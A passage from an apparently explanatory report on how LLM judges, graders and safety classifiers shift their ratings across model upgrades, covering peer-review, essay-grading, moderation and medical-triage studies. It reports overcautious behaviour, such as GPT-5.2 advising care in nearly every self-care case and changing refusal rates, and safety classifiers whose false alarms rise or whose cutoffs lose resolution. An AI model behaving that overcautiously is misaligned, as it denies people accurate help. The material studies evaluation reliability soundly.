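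Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same rating. Its average rating was more lenient than its predecessor's, but an average is not very informative when the judge hardly distinguishes between proposals. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed. At most 7% of the pool could have been rated above the common value, so at least three quarters of the new selection tied with proposals that missed out and were chosen by the tie-breaking rule. The old version was already unreliable, with an agreement of only 0.34 between two of its own runs. Zhang and Yang therefore attribute only about 14 points of the turnover to the change of version, an effect much less clear than the loss of resolution.

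### Did the new versions simply know more?

Two versions might rate a proposal differently because one has information the other lacks. For instance, a newer model may have been trained on more papers and so recognise an old idea in the proposal. If that were the whole explanation, giving both versions the same information should make their ratings agree.

Zhang and Yang tried this with two kinds of added text. One was a packet of neutral facts about the proposal, such as its planned datasets. The other was a "defect certificate", which listed problems reviewers found, such as a missing discussion of whether an algorithm would still converge. Each had a placebo of similar form. The placebo facts were true but general, such as a definition of reinforcement learning, and the placebo certificate listed the defects of a different proposal. Without the placebos, the effect of a longer prompt could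 be mistaken for an effect of the information.

The facts made little difference. In the placebo comparison, the gap between the Qwen versions fell from 0.32 standard deviations to 0.24 with the real facts and 0.15 with irrelevant placebo facts. For Gemma, it fell from 0.26 to 0.23 and 0.15. The placebo facts closed at least as much of the gap as the real ones, so any effect probably came from the format.

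Certificates reduced the gap on flawed proposals by about a third of a standard deviation for Qwen but had almost no effect for Gemma. An exploratory comparison between real and placebo certificates looked promising, so Zhang and Yang planned a replication on Mistral. The replication found no effect, but it used only 33 proposals, and its margin of error was wide enough to allow a moderate effect in either direction.

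These results are good evidence against the simple explanation that the newer model has more background facts, but weaker evidence against knowledge in general. Another language model wrote the packets, and the facts overlapped with only about 5% of the defects that reviewers had verified, compared with about 29% for the certificates. Notes from a human expert might have brought the versions closer together, but nobody has tested that.

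Prior exposure to the proposals may also have mattered a little. The new Qwen could identify 29% of the proposals it was asked about and the old one 12%, and the gap between their ratings was 0.155 standard deviations larger for proposals the new one recognised. Supplying real facts reduced this excess to 0.04, while supplying placebo facts did not change it. But the recognised proposals were also older and better, and the change was too small to rule out chance. The shift towards leniency was nearly as large for submissions from 2026, which are too recent for the models to have seen in training.

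The placebo certificates, which listed defects from other proposals, unexpectedly lowered the ratings of clean proposals. The drop was 0.95 points for the old Qwen and only 0.30 for the new one, so the versions also differed in how much official-sounding text influenced them. This difference could matter in moderation if a deployer shows the model user reports alongside each message. An upgrade that made the model give less weight to those reports would change which messages it labels "high risk", though possibly for the better.

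### Where the Mistral ratings collapsed

The judge gave almost everything the same rating, but Zhang and Yang found no sign that it had failed to read the proposals or that the researchers' software had misread its answers. All 252 answers they checked contained a readable rating. The written explanations were specific to each proposal and shared, on average, less than 5% of their three-word phrases with one another. Someone who read a few of them would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

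The new version could also still find flaws. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, without giving a rating, it listed an average of 8.75 for the flawed anchors and 8.0 for the clean ones. The old version had listed slightly more for the clean anchors than for the flawed ones. The new version seems to have had the relevant information but lost it when converting its assessment into a number, the step represented by $g$ in the formula.

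Rewording the request partly restored the range of ratings. Under the original prompt, about 90% of the anchors got the same rating, however random the researchers made the model's output. Under a paraphrase, that share fell to between 50% and 73%, depending on the randomness setting. The spread of the ratings was still at least 42% below the old version's. The old version's spread hardly changed under the paraphrase, so a deployer who had tested several wordings before the upgrade would have seen no reason to worry about wording.

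The collapse didn't happen on another task, in which the same two Mistral versions rated 48 short pieces of code, half of them with a deliberately added bug. No more than 31% of the new version's ratings fell on any one value, and it separated good code from bad almost as well as the old version did. It was much more lenient, though, and the average rating rose from 5.04 to 6.83. The same upgrade was therefore a resolution failure on research proposals but looked more like an origin change on code.

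### Are newer models stricter?

A new judge can be harsher than the last, but some developers wrongly expect this every time. *The Eval Pickle* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, describes a product whose quality score falls from 0.91 to 0.83 over a year, even though the product hasn't got worse, because of three judge upgrades, each "a few points stricter than the last".

Qwen 3.6 was reliably more lenient than Qwen 3.5, so newer models are not always stricter. Zhang and Yang also tested two pairs of commercial models on the same anchors. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's more capable "pro" model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its "flash" model. The DeepSeek models are different tiers rather than successive releases, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of model age, but they show that a more capable judge isn't necessarily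 stricter.

Essay grading gives similarly mixed results. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Three of the five upgrades in the study made the grades stricter and two made them more lenient:

| Upgrade | Change in average grade |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
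| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 |

The two Sonnet upgrades changed strictness in opposite directions, so earlier upgrades don't predict the next one, even within one model family. The direction can also depend on what the model is grading. Sonnet 4.6 was much stricter than 4.5 on the Portuguese essays but slightly more lenient on four sets of English essays, by about 3% of the scale on average. Sunkavalli warns that the English results depend on how the prompt is worded, so a general statement about the model's strictness is even less useful.

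The best support for the common belief that upgrades make models stricter comes from peer review. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found that six of eleven upgrades cut the share of papers a model would accept by 25 to 71 percentage points, while the other five changed it by at most 12. None of these studies chose its upgrades at random, so pooling their results wouldn't reliably show how often strictness rises. It's reasonable to expect some product lines to become much stricter, but a deployer can't set a new cutoff by assuming that this has happened.

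A newer judge is also not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive releases from the company MiniMax on three sets of judging tasks, and none of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain.

The direction of change also varies among safety classifiers. Perspective's later version labeled far fewer texts toxic, while most of the large shifts that Shire and Kim measured were increases in false alarms. The old version's mistakes may predict the direction better than age does. Qwen became more lenient after underrating clean proposals, and Gemma became stricter on flawed proposals after overrating them. But a deployer needs cases with trustworthy human labels to identify those mistakes.

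### From research proposals to safety labels

The main experiment used ratings of the scientific soundness of research proposals, which aren't safety labels, but some safety labels have the same format. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, has models rate the failures of AI agents from 1 to 10, and Anthropic's moderation prompt uses a risk level from 0 to 3. In both cases a model has to reduce an assessment with several parts to one number, so any of the three changes could occur.

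The evidence from safety classifiers is strongest for origin changes. Shire and Kim found that a shift and a stretch of the whole scale, neither of which reorders the cases, together explained most of the changes in false-alarm rates they measured. They also explained 17 of the 22 comparisons in which the rate changed by a factor of more than 1.5.

The evidence for order changes is weaker. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) documents successive versions of a small safety classifier. Between versions 1 and 1.3, its developers added 13,827 examples of attacks and harmful content, and the false-alarm rate on one test set rose from 35% to 47%. A simple origin change could explain that increase.

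Version 1.4 is harder to explain that way. After training on more examples of financial fraud and similar attacks, it did worse on a set of ordinary chat messages, which the developers attribute to flagging too many of them. Yet on another test set, it caught 88.5% of harmful prompts, down from 91.6%. If the new version had only raised all its scores, it would have caught at least as many. But the drop is only about nine prompts out of 296, so it is weak evidence of reordering. The uneven results of successive Llama Guard versions also suggest reordering, but Meta changed the definitions of harm at the same time.

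Loss of resolution occurs in safety models, though the clearest example compares two designs rather than two versions. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested a guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict and one that produces a score directly. Their overall accuracy on harmful answers was nearly the same, but the reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the cutoff. When Na allowed only 1% of harmless answers to be flagged, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) likewise found that reasoning can improve a safety classifier's accuracy and still make it miss more harmful content at a strict cutoff.

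The loss here is less complete than in Mistral's case, because a score of zero or one still separates most harmful answers from harmless ones. A vendor could still cause this loss by replacing a direct classifier with a reasoning one under the same product name. Customers who use a cutoff of 0.5 might notice no change, but those who need very few false alarms could find that no cutoff works for them any more.

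The sizes of the shifts in Zhang and Yang's experiment don't transfer to moderation. Qwen's shift towards leniency nearly disappeared when the two versions rated code instead of research proposals, and there's no reason to think that moderation is more like rating proposals than code review is. No experiment seems to have had successive versions of a general model rate the same messages for risk, with Zhang and Yang's checks for ties, reordering and added information.

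The information test is the part most likely to give a different result. Neutral facts did little to reduce disagreement between two judges of research proposals, but a moderation model may miss a harmful message because it hasn't learned a new slang name for a drug. Giving both versions the definition could then remove most of their disagreement. This case also violates the formula's assumption that both versions have the same $z(x)$ and differ only in how they turn it into a score. A version that has learned the slang assesses the message itself differently, even if its weights, offset and scale haven't changed.

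## Whether the cutoff moved or the model's reading of the case

Suppose a moderation model labels 8% of messages "high risk", and its successor labels 15% of the same messages that way. The new version may rate some messages as more dangerous, perhaps because it detects coded threats that the old one missed. Or it may rate the messages exactly as before but use a lower cutoff for "high risk", which changes what the label means. The extra flags give the deployer new information about the messages only in the first case, where the label still stands for the same level of danger.

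Label counts can't show whether the cutoff moved or the model's reading of the case changed, because raising every score by 10 has the same effect on the labels as lowering the cutoff by 10. Accuracy figures don't show this either, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* points out. Researchers need a second measurement from the same model, such as a number given beside the label or its rating of a written assessment that another version produced. The best evidence from both methods comes from peer review, where the label is "reject" rather than "high risk".

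### The same papers under twenty models

In November 2026, Guo asked twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference. The conference had not yet made its decisions, so no model could have learned them in training. Each model filled in the official review form, which ends with a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as a vote to accept.

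Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers, while Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, voted to accept 10% of them. On another comparison of 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash voted to accept 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen voted to accept 15%. Across both comparisons, 127 papers went from accept to reject and none went the other way.

That one-way movement is informative even though the newer versions accepted so few papers. Opus 5.5 accepted about 18 of the 183. If its choices had been unrelated to those of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.6 would have rejected about seven of those 18. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain the drop in acceptances, because when Guo reran these four models on a sample of 24 papers, at most five papers switched between accepted and rejected.

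### The percentile at which a 2 becomes a 3

After each review, Guo asked the model where the paper ranked among all submissions, from 0 for the weakest to 100 for the strongest. Sorting a version's papers by this percentile shows its implied cutoff, the point where its ratings change from 2 to 3. For all twelve models that Guo analysed this way, a single cutoff separated every paper rated 2 from every paper rated 3.

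The table gives the results for the smaller sample. Human reviewers gave 31% of their ratings of these papers on the accept side.

| Model | Accept share | Implied cutoff (percentile) | Median percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 42.5 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 55.5 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% | 58.5 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 58.5 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 52.5 | 45 |
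| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 60.5 | 75 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% | 62.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 29% | 68.5 | 65 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4% | 60.5 | 56.5 |

The two Gemini versions had nearly the same cutoff for accepting papers, but the newer one rated the papers much lower, so it accepted a smaller share of them.

The Opus line shows both kinds of change, a higher cutoff in one update and lower ratings of the papers in another. From 4.6 to 4.7, the median percentile stayed at 55 while the cutoff rose by 13 points, and the accept share fell from 82% to 46%. From 4.8 to 5, the cutoff stayed at 58.5 while the median fell by 11 points, and the accept share fell from 54% to 17%. The two drops would have looked similar to a venue that saw only the votes.

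GPT Sol fits neither description. Its cutoff and median both fell by about 8 points, which should roughly cancel out, yet the accept share dropped from 29% to 4%. The newer version must have scored fewer papers far above its median, leaving almost all papers below the cutoff. This is closer to the scores separating papers less well than to the whole scale shifting.

This method assumes that both versions use the percentile scale in the same way. If a new version placed every paper 10 points higher and also raised its cutoff by 10, its votes would be the same, and the higher cutoff would reflect only a different use of the scale. The placements can, however, be checked against human ratings. A third of Guo's sample came from the bottom 30% of submissions by human rating, a third from the middle 54% and a third from the top 16%, so the median paper in the sample is at about the 57th percentile.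 By that measure, Opus 4.6 placed the papers about right and was lenient because its cutoff was low, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was lenient because it placed them too high.

The models may also have picked percentiles to match their ratings, which they had just given in the same conversation. Guo therefore asked for the percentile again in a fresh session, without any review. The median was then 65 for Opus 4.6 and 41 for Opus 5.5, a gap of 24 points instead of 10. So the two versions probably disagree about the papers more than the table suggests, and the cutoff may explain less of the drop.

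The answer also depends on which number the researcher asks for. Guo had the models estimate each paper's chance of acceptance as well, and on that scale all twelve had a cutoff between 30% and 39%, so by this measure the cutoff hardly moved between versions. But these estimates may add little to the ratings, since they clustered near 50% for papers rated 3 and between 25% and 30% for papers rated 2. The percentiles seem to hold more independent information. On papers with known decisions from the previous year, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance (an AUC of 0.49), while its percentiles reached 0.66.

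### Why the same cutoff gives different amounts of drift

Moving the cutoff changes the label only for cases between the old cutoff and the new one, so the size of the drift depends on which cases are labeled. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 was 68 points on the small sample, 52 on the random papers and 44 on another set of 57. It was only 14 on 21 papers from the previous year's conference.

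Opus 4.6's low cutoff accounts for much of this. It gave the new submissions a median percentile of 55, above its cutoff of 42.5, but gave the previous year's papers a median of 35, below the cutoff. Excluding papers it said it recognised, it accepted 82% of the new submissions and 28% of the older papers. Opus 5.5 placed both groups below its cutoff on average and accepted few papers from either. A deployer who compared the two versions only on the older papers would have badly underestimated the upgrade's effect on new ones.

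Versions can also differ in how they read papers they recognise. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the previous year's papers that it said it recognised, including three that the conference had rejected and one that its authors had withdrawn. Its record on comparable papers predicted about five acceptances. Opus 5.5 accepted five of the 14 papers it said it recognised, as its record predicted. Guo left these reviews out of the comparisons between versions, and including them changes the gaps on new submissions by at most one point.

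### Exchanging the critiques

A reviewer first writes down a paper's strengths and weaknesses, then turns them into a rating. Guo swapped the written critiques between versions to find out which step had changed.

Guo first removed every score from the reviews, along with every sentence about accepting or rejecting the paper. Each version then rated the stripped critiques in a fresh session, both its own and the other version's, without seeing the papers. For Opus on 79 papers, the accept shares were approximately:

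| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique by Opus 4.6 | 28% | 50% |
| Critique by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

In their original reviews, Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of these papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 14%. Guo splits this 51-point drop into three terms.

The critique term is the effect of changing the text while keeping the scorer the same. The accept share falls from 28% to 0% with Opus 4.6 as scorer and from 50% to 7% with Opus 5.5, an average drop of 35 points.

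The scorer term is the effect of changing the scorer while keeping the text the same. The accept share rises by 22 points on the older critiques and by 7 on the newer ones, for an average of +14 after rounding. The newer version was more lenient than the older one when given only a written critique.

The verdict term covers the part of the drop that the critiques don't account for. Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of papers when it reviewed them but only 28% when it rated its own critiques, a difference of 37 points, compared with 7 points for Opus 5.5. The verdict term is therefore −30 points, and the three terms add up to the total drop of 51 points.

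It's tempting to take the critique term as the change in reading and the other two as the change in the cutoff, but the verdict term is ambiguous. Opus 4.6 may simply have been generous when it gave its own ratings. Or it may have noticed merits in the papers that it didn't write down, in which case part of the verdict term also belongs to the reading. Guo tested this by repeating the exchange with the paper in view:

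| Versions | Scorer sees | Total change | Critique term | Scorer term | Verdict term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 → 5.5 (22 papers) | Critique | −68 | −47 | +17 | −39 |
| Opus 4.6 → 5.5 (22 papers) | Critique and paper | −68 | −36 | −14 | −18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash → 4 Hydrogen (24 papers) | Critique | −71 | −51 | +1 | −21 |
| GPT-6 Sol → 6.1 Sol (24 papers) | Critique | −25 | −4 | 0 | −21 |
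| GPT-6 Sol → 6.1 Sol (24 papers) | Critique and paper | −25 | −21 | −12 | +9 |

When the scorer can see the paper as well as the critique, the verdict term for Opus shrinks by about half, so the critiques had indeed left out things that mattered to the rating. The scorer term changes sign, with Opus 5.5 going from 17 points more lenient than Opus 4.6 to 14 points stricter. Whether Opus 5.5 has the higher bar thus depends on what it is looking at. With the paper in view, the two versions differed only when they saw Opus 4.6's critique beside it, in which case Opus 4.6 accepted 64% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 36%. When they saw Opus 5.5's critique instead, both accepted 14%.

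For GPT Sol, the critiques seem not to contribute to the drop when the scorer sees only the text, but they account for most of it when the scorer also sees the paper. The text-only result is partly a floor effect, because both versions accepted at most 8% of the stripped critiques, so the rate had little room to fall. The result is clearest for Gemini, where most of the drop comes from the critiques and almost none from the scorer. This is consistent with the two versions' nearly equal cutoffs.

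### More faults or harsher words

A newer version's critiques could lower the rating because they point out more faults or because they describe the same faults more harshly. Guo had another model rewrite the Opus critiques in neutral language, keeping every technical point and dropping words such as "serious" and "fundamental". GPT-6.1 Sol then rated them. Replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's cut the accept share by 35 percentage points with the original wording and by 24 with the neutral wording, so about two thirds of the effect comes from the technical points themselves.

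The neutral critiques from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 from Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses listed for 30 of the papers against the text and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. If that check is right, Opus 5.5 found about twice as many real faults, and its lower ratings reflect a more thorough reading. But a model did the checking, and a long list of real faults doesn't show that a paper deserves rejection. Opus 5.5 accepted far fewer of the papers than human reviewers did, and its percentiles correlated with the human ratings about as well as those of Opus 4.6 did (0.43 and 0.44).

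The faults raised in reviews also differed between versions. Concerns about novelty appeared in 18% of Opus 4.6's reviews and in 46% to 83% of those by the later Claude models. Concerns about significance fell from 41% of reviews under Opus 4.6 to 21% under Opus 5.5. Such a change can reorder papers as well as lower their ratings. On 57 papers, the two versions mostly agreed on the order, with percentiles that correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version on the smaller sample.

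Zhang and Yang found something similar in their judges of research proposals. For two of their three pairs of models, most rating changes of at least one point came with a change in the defects that the judge cited. But they compared explanations without exchanging them, so a lower rating could have determined which defects the judge cited. Guo's exchange is better evidence that the text affects the rating.

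### Telling the model how many to accept

Stating the cutoff in the prompt did not bring Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 into agreement, which suggests that the cutoff may not be the whole problem. Guo told the models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions and asked them to give a 3 or a 4 to roughly the top 30%. Opus 5.5 still gave those scores to 12% of papers, while Opus 4.6 went up from 82% to 92%. On papers that both had reviewed, the gap was 79 points.

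The instruction amounts to a cutoff at the 70th percentile. A model that accepts 92% of a fairly ordinary sample is either not applying that cutoff or placing nearly every paper above it. It also rates each paper separately, with no count of earlier acceptances, so it can't correct for having accepted far too many. The same would apply to a moderation prompt that says about 2% of messages are high risk.

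Other changes to the instructions shifted individual models' acceptance rates but didn't close the gap. Without the standard prompt's reminder that most submissions don't get in, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Replacing the usual long system prompt with a single line lowered Opus 4.6 to 57% and changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings, which still left a gap of 43 points. That gap was smaller only because the shorter prompt made the older version stricter, so a deployer who took it for progress would be mistaken.

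### A shift that correlation doesn't show

Developers often choose a rating model by how well its ratings correlate with human ones, but correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness. Suppose human graders give three essays 400, 600 and 800 points and a model gives them 270, 470 and 670. The correlation is perfect, but if the pass mark is 600, the second essay passes under the human scores and fails under the model's.

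In Sunkavalli's essay study, twelve models graded each Portuguese essay three times. All of them correlated with the human grades at between 0.47 and 0.56, but they differed in how strictly they graded. On a scale of 1,000, the most lenient, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human grades and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. The human grades came from websites that correct practice essays, so the comparisons with them are only as reliable as those graders, but the spread between the models doesn't depend on them.

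Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays in four sets, and two trained people graded each essay. The two people differed in average strictness by no more than 1% of the scale, while the strictest and most lenient of the eleven models differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but by standard deviation, a fairer measure, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

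All five upgrades in the study changed strictness by more than chance would explain. Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which an upgrade would change a model's strictness while its agreement with human graders stayed practically the same. The measure of agreement was weighted kappa, which compares the grades themselves and penalises large differences more than small ones. A change in kappa of less than 0.02 would have counted as no change.

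The prediction failed for all five upgrades. Agreement clearly changed in four of them. For example, it fell from 0.36 to 0.25 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5, and rose from 0.18 to 0.33 when Nova 2 Lite replaced Nova Lite. But the correlation changed by no more than about 0.03 in any upgrade, so anyone who tracked only the correlation would have missed the drift. For the newer Sonnet, the correlation rose slightly while the average grade fell by 133 points.

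The fifth upgrade, from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, shows that kappa can miss a shift too. Kappa was 0.38 for both versions, although the old version's grades averaged 30 points above the human grades and the new version's averaged 40 points below.

These results can't show whether the newer models judged the essays to be worse or graded the same faults more strictly, because the models returned only grades and there were no critiques to exchange. A side experiment suggests that the last step, turning an assessment into a number, matters a good deal. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall grade instead of five grades for separate skills, the models' strictness on the same essays changed by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human grades, and the direction depended on the model.

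The models' strictness also wasn't always constant. Compared with human graders, they were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four English sets. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Adding a fixed number of points to every grade can't correct a difference that depends on essay quality.

### Ratings of harm and urgency

Papers and essays are very different from threats and medical symptoms, and few studies compare how general-purpose models rate the same cases for harm or risk. The most direct comparison is a small check in *MUSE*, a platform for testing the safety of chatbots (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 labeled the same 190 items by how far a chatbot's answer had helped with a harmful request, and they agreed on 83.7%. GPT-4o gave the most serious label to 12.1% of the items and GPT-5.2 to 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements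 about that label, only GPT-4o had given it.

The one-way pattern resembles Guo's, except that here the newer model used the adverse label less. A higher cutoff for the most serious label would explain this, but so would the newer model being better at recognizing answers that sound dangerous and contain nothing useful. Wang and colleagues ran the check to choose a grader, not to compare versions, and the two models are several releases apart.

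Clinical urgency offers more data. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 OpenAI models 45 descriptions of symptoms that real people had posted online. Each model labeled every case ten times as an emergency, a case for a doctor but not an emergency, or a case for self-care. Two physicians had agreed on the correct labels. If advice to seek care counts as the adverse label, the error rates for four of the models, all with reasoning switched on, are:

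| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 15% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 99% |

GPT-5.2 recommended seeking care in almost every case. It also seems to have labeled nearly 90 of its 300 answers on non-emergency cases as emergencies, so it was too cautious both about when to see a doctor and about what counts as an emergency. The change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 looks like a lower cutoff for "see a doctor", because misses fell and false alarms rose. The change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 doesn't, because both error rates rose slightly, though the small rise in misses could be chance. All the false-alarm rates come from 13 self-care cases, and only two of the 45 cases were emergencies.

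The repeated runs roughly indicate the score behind the label. A case that a model labels "self-care" in four runs out of ten is probably closer to the cutoff than one it never labels that way. o4-mini-high, a variant that reasons for longer, gave the right answer in 48% of its runs on self-care cases, but gave it at least once for 10 of the 13 cases. Many of these cases were near the cutoff, where a small shift in a later version would change the usual label. Kopka and colleagues didn't ask for a probability or a percentile, which would have let them estimate the cutoff directly.

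An older comparison suggests that a new version can become more cautious on one question and more accurate on another. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* reports that Levkovich and Elyoseph had ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 assess the same fictional patients. ChatGPT-3.5 rated the risk of a suicide attempt lower than mental health professionals did, while ChatGPT-4 roughly matched them. For suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT-3.5 matched the professionals and ChatGPT-4 gave higher ratings. A deployer who lowered both of ChatGPT-4's ratings to correct its overestimate of suicidal thoughts would have made its rating of attempt risk less accurate.

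Other studies compare how versions behave rather than how they rate a case. *Beyond Simulations* gave three successive OpenAI models 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. For questions in the "high" category, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. The category has only five questions, and a model can answer directly even when it classifies the risk as high. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. GPT-4.1 refused most often on political figures and GPT-5 on abortion, so a general loosening probably doesn't explain the whole change.

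Many medical studies can't show whether the cutoff or the model's reading of the case changed, because they compare vendors on a single date. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of respiratory cases in 4.7% of its answers and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%, but it tested only one version of each. When researchers repeat their questions later, they may not be able to distinguish the effect of a new version from ordinary variation. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put the same 12 scenarios to three chatbots in 2024 and 2025. Gemini changed seven of its answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four, but some of those changes could have occurred between two runs on the same day.

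Combining the existing studies won't fill the gap, because many of them don't record which version they tested. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, raised this problem about a review of language models in mental health care, which had pooled results under names such as "GPT-4". OpenAI released several versions under that name, and some studies reported only that they had used "ChatGPT". The publication date sometimes narrows the possibilities, since a study published in September 2023 can't have used a version released that November, but it doesn't show which earlier version produced the ratings.

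## What "likely" and "uncertain" stand for in different models

Label drift can affect uncertainty words too. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers that two drugs are "unlikely" to interact. The pharmacy could ask the model what percentage "unlikely" stands for in someone else's report, measure how sure the model is when it uses the word itself, or check how often answers containing the word are right.

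The percentage a model assigns to a word when asked, how sure it is when it uses the word, and how often it is then right can all differ. A model might put "likely" at 75%, use the word only when it would give the same answer nine times out of ten, and be right half the time. The stated percentage is therefore not a reliable guide to the model's own answers. To judge how far to rely on an answer marked "uncertain", a deployer has to know how sure the model is when it uses the word and, above all, how often it is right. Much of the research that compares many models measures the stated percentage, which is easier because it doesn't require questions with known answers.

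### "Uncertain" at 60% and at 80%

The most direct measure of a word's worth is the share of correct answers among those that contain it, which Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, call marker confidence. For version $v$ and word $w$, it is

$$a_v(w) = \frac{\text{correct answers from } v \text{ that contain } w}{\text{all answers from } v \text{ that contain } w}$$

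Suppose the old version of a model answers 1,000 questions and labels 200 of its answers "uncertain". Of those, 120 are correct, so $a_v$ is 60%. For the new version, $a_v$ is 80%. The table shows two ways this increase could happen.

| | Old version | New version knows more | New version hedges more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with "uncertain" | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Correct among them | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) | 480 (80%) |
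| Answers without it | 800 | 800 | 400 |
| Correct among them | 720 (90%) | 720 (90%) | 360 (90%) |

In the middle column, the new version uses "uncertain" on the same 200 questions but gets 40 more of them right. In the last column, it gives the same answers as the old version but adds "uncertain" to 400 more of them. Those 400 are 90% correct, the same rate as the answers without the word, so they raise the accuracy of answers marked "uncertain" to 80%.

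If the deployer sends every "uncertain" answer to a pharmacist, the pharmacist would find 80 errors in 200 answers before the upgrade, and either 40 in 200 or 120 in 600 after it. The second case triples the number of answers to review but leaves 40 errors unreviewed instead of 80. Answers labeled "uncertain" are 80% accurate in both cases, so a deployer also needs to know how often each version uses that label.

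Small samples make a word's measured accuracy unreliable. If the true accuracy is 60%, a sample of ten answers could easily yield an accuracy anywhere from 30% to 90%. Ten is the minimum that Liu and colleagues required in their main analysis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 60% to 80%, a deployer would need about 80 "uncertain" answers from each version.

### What people mean by these words

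People don't agree on what these words mean either. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compared 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that the average probability people assigned varied only modestly between studies for most expressions, but not for "possible". According to Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled a different set of studies and got an average of 46%.

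Individuals seem to interpret "likely" more consistently than groups do. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains that one person may always take it to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%, although some studies dispute that individuals are even this consistent. Official definitions also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 60–90% for NATO and 66–100% for the UN's climate panel.

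An official definition doesn't help much if readers don't know it. European guidelines for drug labels use "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of cases. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed health studies in which the average lay estimate for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%. If a chatbot used "rare" as the guidelines define it, a typical patient's estimate would be at least 70 times too high.

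### The numbers models give when asked

Early language models hardly responded to probability words. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) had GPT-2 choose between a fitting and an unfitting probability word for a sentence. It did no better than chance, while human annotators chose correctly about 90% to 97% of the time.

Two years later, in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten models sentences in which a named speaker calls something "likely", "possible" and so on, and asked how probable the speaker thinks it is. Seven of the models matched the usual human answers more closely than the average person did.

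However, what the models had learned about the facts distorted their answers. The question was only about what the speaker believes, so the truth of the statement shouldn't matter. But when statements were plainly true or false, such as claims about a country's capital, the models' average answer for "possible" was 49.5 points higher for true statements than for false ones. For "uncertain", the gap was only about 6 points in most models. People showed a much smaller effect overall.

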